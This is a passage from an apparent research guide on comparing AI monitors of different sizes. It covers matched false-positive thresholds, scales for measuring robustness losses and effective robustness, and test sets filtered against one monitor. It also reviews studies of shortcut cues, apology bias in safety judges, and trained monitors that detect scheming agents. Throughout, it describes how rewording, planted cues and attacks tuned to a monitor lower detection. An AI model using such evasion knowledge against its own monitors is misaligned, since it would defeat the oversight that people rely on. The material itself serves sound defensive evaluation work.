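Monitors of different sizes should be compared within the same model family. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, in 21 model judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least, at 0.002, and Qwen3 8B had the most, at 0.192. Those two models have different developers and training, so the gap can't be attributed to size. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125, is a closer comparison for Pro, but Google hasn't published the size of either model. Open families with several published sizes are better suited to comparing monitors by size.

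Both monitors also need the same training transcripts, labels and teacher. The best learning rate often differs between sizes, so the developer can tune it separately for each monitor, using the same number of trials and only ordinary validation transcripts.

A prompt can suit one monitor but not another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions about Taiwan. Changing one placeholder character in the prompt's example answer raised a model with 675 billion parameters from last place, at 58.2%, to first, at 83.9%, because the model copied the kind of letters used in the example. With the same prompt, another model lost only 17 questions out of 60,389. It is therefore safer to run every monitor with several prompts, written before anyone has seen results on the edited transcripts, and to publish the result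 for each. Verdicts that a program can't read should be counted separately, since a small monitor may judge a transcript correctly but ignore the required format.

Both monitors must see the same part of each transcript. If the smaller monitor has a shorter context window, the main comparison should use only transcripts that fit in both windows.

Whether a monitor reasons before it answers can affect its results independently of its size. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B missed markedly less misbehaviour in its reasoning version than in the version of the same size that answers directly. Comparing a small monitor that answers directly with a large one that reasons would therefore mix the effect of size with that of reasoning. To separate them, the developer can test each size with and without reasoning, under the same token limit. More reasoning doesn't always help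 much. When Huang, Chen and colleagues raised one model's limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 0.2 points and the cost by 72%.

The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an operator with a fixed budget could get about eight verdicts from the small monitor for the cost of one from the 32-billion-parameter monitor, and average the scores. A comparison at equal cost may therefore favour a different monitor from a comparison using one verdict from each. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the one using a single verdict from each monitor isolates the effect of size.

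### Matching the thresholds

*AutoMonitor-Bench* found that false-positive rates varied between monitors about as much as miss rates did. A monitor that flags a fifth of all harmless transcripts will probably still flag many reworded attacks, simply because it flags so much. To remove this advantage, the developer runs both monitors on the same 1,000 harmless transcripts from ordinary work and sets each threshold so that the monitor flags 50 of them. The thresholds may be 0.7 for one monitor and 0.4 for the other, but both monitors now have a measured false-positive rate of 5%.

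Matching monitors by false positive rate is only approximate. If a monitor flags 50 of 1,000 harmless transcripts, its true rate could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.5%. Coarse scores can also leave no threshold that gives the target rate. Suppose the target is 5%, and a monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 gives 3% of harmless transcripts a score of 8 or more and another 6% a score of 7. A threshold of 8 flags 3% of them and a threshold of 7 flags 9%, but flagging a random third of the transcripts that score 7, along with all those that score higher, gives 5%. Where the model's output probabilities are available, a score calculated from them avoids most ties.

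The developer then keeps these thresholds for every edited set. If a monitor reacts strongly to the word "override", for example, resetting its threshold on harmless transcripts that contain the word would raise the threshold and remove the false alarms that a fixed threshold would show. The AUROC on the edited set helps to distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of ability to separate harmful from harmless transcripts, as in Biswas's tests.

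### Which monitor lost more?

Even with matched thresholds, the answer for the two monitors depends on the scale:

| Measure of the loss | Small (80% to 60%) | Large (95% to 80%) | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | Small |
| Share of its original detections | 25% | 16% | Small |
| Growth in misses | 2 times | 4 times | Large |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.56 | Large |

The log-odds of a detection rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They fall by 0.98, from 1.39 at 80% to 0.41 at 60%. For the large monitor, they fall by 1.56 (calculated before rounding), from 2.94 to 1.39.

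The drop in percentage points shows an operator how many more attacks will get through. If 1,000 such attacks occur, rewording lets 200 more past the small monitor and 150 more past the large one. The change in log-odds is better suited to measuring how strongly the words affect a monitor's scores. A monitor that starts at 95% may score most transcripts far above its threshold, so a large drop in the scores changes few verdicts. If both monitors' scores follow a logistic distribution, which is close to a bell curve, with the same spread, equal drops in score produce equal changes in log-odds. The drop that takes the large monitor from 95% to 80% would then take the small one from 80% to 46%. The small monitor fell only to 60%, so by this measure the words affected it less. The assumption about the distributions may be false, so the developer should check it against the actual scores.

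Some results don't depend on the scale. If the small monitor had fallen from 96% to 60%, it would have started above the large one and finished below it, so it would have lost more on every scale that gives a higher value to a higher detection rate. In the example, the small monitor fell from 80% to 60% and the large one from 95% to 80%. These ranges don't overlap, so either fall can be the larger one, depending on the scale. A developer who reports such a result should give it in both percentage points and log-odds and say whether both show the same monitor losing more.

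Any ranking is fragile when scores are close together. In *Reliability without Validity*, the agreement scores of all 21 judges fell within 13.5 points on one benchmark but ranged over 60.4 points on another. Rankings changed between benchmarks, and where scores were close, small differences moved judges many places. If every monitor catches 97% to 99% of the original transcripts, the developer needs harder transcripts to compare them.

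### Effective robustness

A developer can avoid choosing a scale by asking whether the large monitor does better on edited transcripts than other monitors with the same ordinary detection rate. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach in a study of 204 models that classify photographs. It compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of pictures with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 1, so the first would count as more robust.

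They plotted accuracy on the ordinary test against accuracy on the new pictures, with both axes on the log-odds scale, and fitted a line through 78 standard models. The line gives the expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ on the new pictures for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. A model's effective robustness is its distance from the line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are its accuracies on the ordinary and the new pictures.

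For monitors, detection rates at the matched thresholds can replace the accuracies. Suppose rewording lowers a small monitor's detection rate from 80% to 60% and a large monitor's from 95% to 80%. Based on their starting rates, a line fitted to 20 other monitors predicts 58% for the small monitor and 84% for the large one after rewording. The small monitor therefore has an effective robustness of +2 points, and the large one has −4.

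Fitting the baseline line requires many monitors. A line fitted to only the two being compared would pass through both points and give each an effective robustness of zero. The line also has to fit well. In Taori and colleagues' study, it explained nearly all the variation on one set of photographs but only 83% on another. They also warn that the baseline may depend on other properties of a model, such as its architecture. If most of the 20 monitors are small, the prediction for a large one is an extrapolation.

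A monitor can have positive effective robustness and still perform poorly. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist small changes to their input had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet versions of one standard model with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the version without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in accuracy on the changed data with and without the training.

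When all monitors lie on the line, their effective robustness is zero, but larger monitors are still the better choice if they have higher detection rates on both ordinary and edited transcripts. Effective robustness measures only whether size helps with edited transcripts beyond what ordinary detection rates would predict.

The study also supports matching the monitors' training data. Training on more varied data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several kinds of new pictures, and it didn't always work. Randomly removing training pictures lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness, a result that *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also cites. For monitors, the variety of the training transcripts may therefore matter more than their number. If the large monitor was trained on transcripts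 from more sources, its advantage may come from those sources rather than its size.

### Counting only the items a monitor got right

Many studies count flips only among items that a model first judged correctly, since its other answers were already wrong. *JevAdvBench* (2026) follows this convention and also reports accuracy under attack. Under this convention, each monitor is scored on a different set of items, which can reverse the ranking of two monitors.

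Suppose 60 of 100 misbehaving transcripts are easy and 40 are hard. The small monitor flags the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The large monitor flags the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. After rewording, the small monitor misses 6 of the easy transcripts. The large one misses 3 easy ones and 15 of the hard ones it had caught, and neither monitor flags anything new. The same verdicts support four different summaries:

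| Measure | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among transcripts that this monitor first flagged | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Flips among the 60 that both first flagged | 10% | 5% |
| Unchanged verdicts among all 100 | 94% | 82% |
| Flagged in both versions, among all 100 | 54% | 72% |

The large monitor seems twice as fragile by the first measure, but only because it had caught hard transcripts that it could then miss once they were altered. On the transcripts that both monitors caught, its verdict flips half as often as the small monitor's. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) uses the third measure, which also counts a stable wrong verdict as a success. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a version of the fourth, contrast consistency applied to rewordings. A score on this measure can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

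Any report of a flip rate should therefore include results on the items that all monitors judged correctly. Those items are mostly easy ones, though, and each weak monitor added to the comparison leaves fewer and easier items. The fourth measure avoids this problem because it covers all 100 transcripts.

Chance causes another selection effect. If a monitor catches borderline transcripts on half its runs, it will miss about half of the ones it caught when it runs again, even if nobody has edited them. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a benchmark of agents tested with and without extra instructions. In cases where agents succeeded at least 80% of the time without the instructions, adding them appeared to lower the success rate by 16.1 points. In trials not used to choose those cases, the drop was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a drop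 of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

The remedy is to select transcripts with one run of the monitor and measure flips with new runs on both the original and edited versions. This matters most if the small monitor's verdicts vary more between runs than the large one's. *JevAdvBench* instead accounts for chance by requiring two correct answers out of three before the attack and two wrong ones out of three after it, and by measuring how often the model errs on the unedited question. It did so in only 4 of 2,388 calls, so chance can explain little of the paper's results.

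### Test sets built against one monitor

A developer might collect difficult transcripts by keeping those that the large monitor misjudged. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how this practice affects comparisons between models. They filtered four existing language datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary.

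Their filter first trains the adversary on part of the training data. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the adversary's internal representations, removes the test items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this on the remaining items. Phang and colleagues then trained all 18 models separately and tested them on each filtered set.

Tests were harder when they had been filtered with stronger adversary models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. But the ranking of the models changed depending on which one was the adversary. Almost every model ranked lower when it had served as the adversary, usually by several places, and none ranked higher.

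In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each test item, and they agreed less often on the items that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. For agents, the equivalent would be transcripts where reviewers disagree about whether the user had given permission. A test set built from the large monitor's errors would also include mislabelled transcripts, which the large monitor may have judged correctly.

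Some of the instability arises simply because the scores are close. Phang and colleagues point out that when all models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can change their order. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Datasets in which people wrote questions to fool a particular model provided weaker evidence because they had targeted few models, though one of those models scored well below chance on the questions written to fool it.

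Taori and colleagues found a related pattern in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Filtering a test set with a medium-sized monitor could similarly make all smaller monitors look equally poor and exaggerate the progress of larger ones.

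A developer who removes the shortcuts that a small monitor can use from a test can't assume that none remain for a larger one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges and showed models only the four possible answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could often answer this way. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance because the filter favoured questions that it had guessed wrong. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still scored 51.5% by using cues that the filter had left in.

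Other filtered sets preserved rankings well. *MMGist* (2026) reduced 23,250 questions about images to 7,262, partly by removing those that models could answer without looking closely at the image. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but the rankings of 27 models before and after filtering correlated at 0.98. Huang, Chen and colleagues removed only the questions that all seven models in a pool answered correctly. They then repeated the selection with one model left out and tested that model on the remaining questions. The ranking stayed the same, and mid-strength models scored within about 3 points of the others' average.

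Mild filtering with several models therefore seems safer than strict filtering with one, although none of these studies is about monitors of agents. A developer who filters with models can compare the model families used for filtering with families that weren't, as *JMedEthicBench* (2026) does for medical safety questions.

### A shared set and separate attacks

A comparison of sizes can avoid the problem in two ways. One is to use a shared set that the developer builds without consulting any of the monitors being compared. As with contrast sets, the editors see no verdicts, and if they need a language model to reword transcripts, they use one from a different family than the monitors. The developer fixes the set before running the monitors and discards items only for reasons unrelated to the verdicts, such as a wrong label. All monitors are then tested on the same edits, so the results can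 be paired.

A shared set doesn't show how a monitor would fare against an attacker who has studied it. For that, the developer builds a separate attack policy against each monitor. The attacker, the feedback, the number of attempts per task and the number of restarts stay the same. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises earlier comparisons of attacks on image models for neglecting such conditions. On tasks not used in developing the attacks, the developer then tests every policy against every monitor. Detection rates among successful attempts might look like this:

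| Attack developed against | Tested on small monitor | Tested on large monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Small monitor | 45% | 75% |
| Large monitor | 60% | 55% |
| Both attacks on each task, flagged each time | 38% | 50% |

The large monitor would seem 30 points better if only the first row were reported, and 5 points worse if only the second were. It is fairer to compare the small monitor's 45% with the large monitor's 55%, because each monitor then faces the attack built for it. The 75% and 60% show how well each attack carries over to the other monitor.

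The last row counts a task as covered only if the monitor catches both attacks on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends combining attacks item by item in this way, because it is hard to act on a finding that one system resists the first attack better and another resists the second better. Combining attacks can also reveal weaknesses that a search against a single monitor missed. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) searched separately for the generated images on which each of several models made its largest errors. On the most complex task, pooling the hard cases from all the searches raised one method's worst measured error to 2.65 times its earlier value, compared with at most 1.58 times for the other methods. The separate searches had therefore understated that method's worst error the most.

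### The difference between two drops

The quantity of interest is the interaction between size and edit, which here means how much more the small monitor loses than the large one. For source transcript $i$, let $s$ be 1 if a monitor flags a version and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$D_i = \big(s_i^{\text{small, original}} - s_i^{\text{small, edited}}\big) - \big(s_i^{\text{large, original}} - s_i^{\text{large, edited}}\big).$$

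The average of $D_i$ over all transcripts is the interaction in percentage points. In the opening example, it is 20 − 15 = 5 points, but in log-odds the interaction is 0.98 − 1.56 = −0.58, which has the opposite sign. To remove the general effect of rewording, the developer can use neutral rewordings as a control, in place of the originals in the formula.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why the calculation should use per-item differences instead of two separate averages. Models tend to find the same items hard, and subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared difficulty. With $n$ independent source transcripts, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of $D_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

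Rewordings of the same transcript aren't independent samples. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, where many questions concern the same paragraph, was about three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent. If 250 source transcripts have four rewordings each, and results for rewordings of the same source have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 rewordings carry as much information as 400 independent transcripts.

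Resampling by source transcript takes this into account. The developer draws 250 sources at random, with repetition allowed, and keeps all versions of each with both monitors' verdicts. The developer calculates the interaction for this sample, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with their paraphrases for the same reason. If many source transcripts come from one scenario, the developer should resample scenarios.

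Verdicts can also vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several runs per transcript reduces this noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging lowers the standard error of a paired comparison on 164 programming problems from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

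### Several training runs

Running one trained monitor repeatedly doesn't show how it would have performed if the developer had trained it again. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI. The training runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models had between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on ordinary test items.

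The same 100 models scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with subject and object exchanged. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on shared words will get this wrong, and some of the 100 did so far more than others. Two monitors with one training run each could differ as much by luck, even if their ordinary detection rates were identical.

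How much a monitor's score varies between training runs may depend on its size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. Error rates on the ordinary test had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Enough runs for one size may therefore be too few for another.

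Suppose the drop after rewording varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points for both sizes. With five runs of each, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sizes' average drops extends about 15 points either way, however many transcripts the developer tests. Detecting a 5-point difference reliably would take about 63 runs of each size. The developer needs these runs to make a claim about small and large monitors in general, but not to choose between two finished monitors. Prompted monitors have no training runs to repeat, so the developer can vary the wording of the prompt instead.

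### How many transcripts?

For two finished monitors, the required number of source transcripts is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $D_i$ and $\delta$ is the smallest interaction worth detecting. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no interaction and an 80% chance of finding one of size $\delta$.

Suppose a pilot test gives a $\sigma$ of 0.6. The developer then needs $7.85 \times 0.36 / 0.05^2$, or about 1,130, source transcripts to detect an interaction of 5 points, and about 283 to detect one of 10 points. Far fewer are needed to detect a change in one monitor. If rewording removes the small monitor's flag from 25% of transcripts and adds one to 5%, about 50 transcripts are enough to detect the 20-point drop in its flag rate. A study that can show that each monitor depends on wording can therefore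 be far too small to show which depends on it more.

For a similar case, a difference of 3 points between two models, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed. He assumes that the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but his variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12 and about 727 questions are enough. The correlation should therefore come from pilot data where possible.

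### What to report

For each monitor, a report on any of the four tests should state the size, family, training data, prompts, reasoning limit, cost per transcript and number of training runs. It should also give the threshold and the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless transcripts. The remaining entries depend on the test:

| Test | Results for each monitor | Control | Resample by |
|---|---|---|---|
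| Contrast sets | Contrast consistency, detection rate, false-positive rate, each by type of edit | Classifier that sees only traces of editing | Source transcript |
| Paraphrase | Detection and false-positive rates before and after; flips among items all monitors judged correctly | Equal number of neutral rewordings | Source transcript |
| Red-team policy | Detection rate among successful attempts, by monitor attacked and monitor tested | Equal attempts and feedback, new tasks | Task |
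| Held-out family | Detection and false-positive rates for every family separately | Same monitor trained with that family and an equal amount of data | Scenario within each family |

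## Do smaller monitors rely on shortcuts more than larger ones?

Nobody has yet shown that smaller monitors rely on shortcuts more than larger ones. Larger monitors tend to do better on unfamiliar agent transcripts, but when researchers planted cues in other kinds of text, the larger model was sometimes misled more easily. There are also plausible arguments on both sides.

### Two opposite expectations

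To judge Tuesday's deletion correctly, a monitor has to compare the command with a request made many steps earlier. Noticing the word "anyway" is much easier. If a small monitor can't learn the comparison, training will still reward it for using any cue that predicts the labels.

A large monitor can learn the comparison, but it can also learn cues that are too subtle for a small one, such as a slight difference in style between the models that wrote the harmless and the misbehaving transcripts. It is better at memorising, too. In the earlier collection of 1,000 transcripts, the rule based on "anyway" was wrong 20 times. A small monitor that follows this rule keeps making those mistakes, so training continues to push it towards a better rule. A large monitor could memorise the 20 exceptions, and training would then do little to teach it to check permission.

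*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) argues that both expectations can be right at different model sizes. Suppose a hard task resembles an easier one with a different answer. The smallest models can do neither, so they guess. Larger models can do the easier task, so they confidently give its answer to the hard one and get it wrong. Still larger models may be able to do the hard task.

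For monitors, following a cue would be the easier task. Suppose three monitors read transcripts in which the word "anyway" points to the wrong verdict. The smallest guesses and is right half the time, the middle one follows the word and is right 5% of the time, and the largest checks whether the action was permitted and is right 95% of the time. Comparing only the smallest and middle monitors would suggest that larger monitors rely on shortcuts more, while comparing only the middle and largest would suggest the opposite. Editing the word would also seem to have no effect on the smallest monitor, but only because it was guessing.

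In one of McKenzie and colleagues' tests, models had to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog" or "pigeon". Small models answered almost at random. In many model families, larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they used the link between beagles and dogs but ignored "not". On several of the other tests, performance also fell as models grew but improved again in the largest ones.

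These tests came from a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of the 99 entries won, so the results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. "Larger" in this study also means trained with more computation, which can come from more data as well as more parameters.

### Cues picked up from the prompt

A monitor can pick up a shortcut without any training. Suppose its prompt includes a few transcripts with their correct verdicts, and the word "anyway" happens to appear in all the transcripts that show misbehavior. The monitor may then treat that word as a sign of misbehavior.

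McKenzie and colleagues include a test of this kind. The prompt contains ten correctly judged bets, in which every good bet won money and every bad bet lost it. The model then has to judge a bet that had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and that happened to win. Small models guessed, while many larger ones called the bet a good decision, which matched the pattern in the examples. GPT-4, a later model, did well.

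In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples, usually reviews, and planted a cue, a neutral word or sentence, in the examples with one of the two labels. They then added the cue to test items with the other label. On one set of film reviews, the added word lowered the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, from 96.0% to 75.4%, but lowered that of the smaller OPT-1.3B only from 90.1% to 84.3%.

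Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on such cues more. Their figures support this for the largest model but don't show a steady trend. OPT-13B lost more percentage points than OPT-1.3B in six of eight comparisons. In five of those, it started above the smaller model and finished below it, so measuring the losses on a different scale wouldn't change which model lost more. But OPT-6.7B lost more than OPT-1.3B in only four of the eight. The comparison between two GPT-2 models is weaker evidence, because the smaller one was close to 50% before anyone added a cue.

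The format of the prompt can also change which size does best. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model on whether one sentence follows from another. Some pairs share nearly all their words although the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer". The table gives the average accuracy on three kinds of misleading pair:

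| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37% | 16% | 43% |
| With three examples | 56% | 24% | 3% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 41% | 58% | 47% |
| With examples and reasoning | 38% | 40% | 53% |

The models rank differently under each of the four prompts. Yuan and colleagues report that larger models relied more on shortcuts unless they reasoned first. But when the prompt contained only the question, the largest model outperformed the others on these pairs.

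The 3% for the largest model reflects a strong tendency to answer "follows". With three examples in the prompt, it also gave that answer to nearly all the overlapping pairs for which it was correct. It didn't answer "follows" nearly as often on ordinary pairs, where three answers were equally common and it was right 58% of the time, so the overlap of words probably did act as a cue. The examples were chosen at random from ordinary data, and other examples might have given a different ranking.

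These studies suggest testing prompted monitors of every size with and without examples, and with several sets of examples. They don't show which cues a monitor would learn from thousands of training transcripts.

### Cues learned in training

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues in training data instead. For example, they added "honestly" to a larger share of restaurant reviews as the star rating rose, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star ones. They tested the models on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. Other cues included formal language, imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway, and comments on a beer's aroma when the task was to rate how the beer felt in the mouth.

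BERT, an older model with about 110 million parameters, lost an average of 33 points of F1 over 12 such tests when the pattern was reversed. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 lost 11 points, and the 13-billion-parameter version lost 16. Both were more robust than BERT on average, but they also differ from it in architecture and training data.

The larger Llama's extra loss comes mostly from one test. When the cue was "honestly" in restaurant reviews, the larger model's score fell by 56 points and the smaller model's by 4. Over the other 11 tests, the larger model lost an average of 12.7 points and the smaller one 12.0. Zhou and colleagues don't mark the 56-point fall as statistically significant, which suggests that the result varied a lot between runs. The study is good evidence that a larger model can still learn shortcuts, but it only weakly supports the claim that the 13-billion-parameter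 model relies on them more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

They also suggest that better models may be more vulnerable to subtle cues because they can detect those cues. Llama 3 8B lost 23 points when the relation between aroma and the correct rating changed, while Llama 2 7B, an older model of about the same size, lost 3. But Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 on some other cues, so this is only one possible explanation.

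A narrower experiment found no benefit from size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on facts about individuals. Planting stronger accidental correlations in the training data made the models, including the larger ones, worse at recalling facts and less likely to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in that data. All of these models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold at 4 or 32 billion parameters.

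### Attacks on trained classifiers

Planted cues test a weakness that researchers already know about. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) instead used programs that searched for short strings of text that would change a classifier's answer when added to an input. For each task, they trained every classifier on 20,000 examples with the same procedure, and repeated the training with at least three random seeds. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

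On film reviews, the strongest attack changed nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest one's. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words. Among Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmful answers but not on spam.

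Size helped more once the models had trained on examples of successful attacks. Larger models then needed fewer examples to become robust, and their defences often transferred better to a different kind of attack. But each example took more computation to train on in a larger model, so small models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation.

Howe and colleagues counted only items that a model classified correctly before the attack, so the test items differed somewhat between model sizes. This matters little for spam, where even the smallest models were about 98% accurate, but more for film reviews, where the smallest Pythia model scored 86% and the largest 96%. The attacks also exploit any weakness, not only learned shortcuts. When a string of odd characters changes a verdict, the classifier may not have learned any rule about those characters from its training data.

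### Prompted safety judges

Most models studied so far classified reviews or other ordinary text. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models that judged which of two chatbot answers was safer. In one test, the models compared an answer with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then gave the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie.

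The measure was the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the copy with the apology, minus the share in which it preferred the original. It reached 98%, with GPT-4 Turbo the most affected judge. A more realistic test compared answers from two different models and measured how much one model's rate of wins changed when its answers gained an apology. The largest change was 15 points. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points, whichever answer it favoured:

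| Judges (larger / smaller) | Apology, same answer | Apology, different answers | Order of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | 66 / 48 | 6 / 12 | 18 / 4 |
| Command R Plus / Command R | 2 / 49 | 1 / 8 | 13 / 0 |
| Mistral Large / 8x7B | 39 / 40 | 1 / 5 | 12 / 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | 46 / 67 | 4 / 10 | 16 / 29 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o mini | 83 / 76 | 13 / 12 | 15 / 23 |

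In the realistic test, an apology influenced the smaller judge more in four of the five families, but the order of the answers influenced the larger judge more in three. Whether smaller judges rely on shortcuts more therefore depends on the shortcut tested, even within one family.

The larger judges in most families agreed with human safety ratings more often, but this didn't guarantee that they would resist cues. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that small models may inherit a bias towards apologies from the larger models used to train them. This is a guess, but monitors trained on another model's verdicts could inherit biases in the same way.

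These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the makers of several haven't published the models' sizes. Newer comparisons don't settle the question. Among Pinneri and Louizos's guards, the smaller model in each family changed its verdicts more often on average, but the averages were unreliable. Xu found almost no correlation between capability and shortfall across nine prompted monitors, but nine is too few to rule out a strong correlation. Fomin's two smallest probed models had the largest drops in performance on unfamiliar datasets, but the larger models came from other families, so size may not explain the difference.

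### Trained monitors of agents

The closest evidence on monitors of agents comes from a 2026 experiment with a method called deliberative monitoring. The researchers trained open models to detect scheming from what an agent did, without access to its private reasoning. The monitors therefore couldn't react to phrases in that reasoning, but commands, file names and the agent's final report can still contain cues.

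The researchers collected labelled transcripts from five sources, including synthetic stories of scheming, covert sabotage of code and harmful work in a shell. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a detailed definition of scheming and wrote an assessment of each transcript in a fixed order: specific observations, the most convincing innocent explanation, the harmful goal the actions might serve, and a conclusion with a score. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the assessments, and the researchers kept the best one for each transcript if it was good enough. They then trained the open models to reproduce these assessments from a much shorter prompt.

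Making the monitor look for an innocent explanation might stop it from reacting to the first alarming detail. But the assessment, like other written reasons, may not determine the score. When the teacher's score contradicted the label, the researchers asked for a new assessment with guidance based on the label. The open models may therefore have learned partly from arguments for a verdict the teacher already knew.

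They tested the monitors on six datasets from environments not used in training. The agents worked as research engineers, personal assistants and office staff, wrote code to set up cloud systems, and operated a computer through its screen. The main measure was the area under the curve for false-positive rates up to 20%, the same range Storf and colleagues used.

In all four families with two sizes, the larger monitor had the better average score:

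- Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters did better than with 4 billion.
- Qwen3 with 32 billion did better than with 8 billion.
- GPT-OSS with 120 billion did better than with 20 billion.
- Nemotron with 120 billion did better than with 30 billion.

If size made no difference, all four comparisons would favour the larger model about one time in 16. The pattern is therefore suggestive and fits the general finding that larger models are more capable. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to capacity here, because some models use a fraction of their parameters for each token.

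Training mattered as well as size. After training, Qwen3.5-27B outperformed its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several small commercial models that were only prompted. The strongest prompted models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, still outperformed it but cost much more to run.

The researchers also varied the number of training transcripts from 204 to 8,688 while keeping the mix of sources almost constant. More data generally helped, and smaller models gained more than larger ones in the same family. The measured advantage of a large monitor therefore depends partly on the amount of training data, and would probably be greater at 204 transcripts than at 8,688.

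Another experiment started with 1,350 transcripts from one synthetic source and added the other sources in turn. Results on the new environments improved overall, though not at every step, and the sources least like the first helped most. We would expect this if the first version of the monitor had learned cues peculiar to its only source. But each added source also brought more transcripts and new kinds of misbehaviour, which may explain the improvement instead.

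Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning afterwards added little for either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B, and the researchers stopped it when the gains were shrinking and they saw early signs of overfitting. The monitors may have begun to learn peculiarities of the training transcripts, but overfitting alone doesn't show which cue, if any, they relied on, or whether the smaller or the larger monitor relied on it more.

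### Why better transfer isn't enough

A higher score in new environments doesn't mean that a monitor relies less on shortcuts, because a large monitor may score higher on familiar transcripts too. Researchers would have to check whether it does better in new environments than its score on familiar transcripts predicts, as in Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness.

The large monitor may also have learned more facts, such as which obscure command opens a cloud database to the public. A small monitor that hasn't learned such a fact can miss the case without relying on a shortcut.

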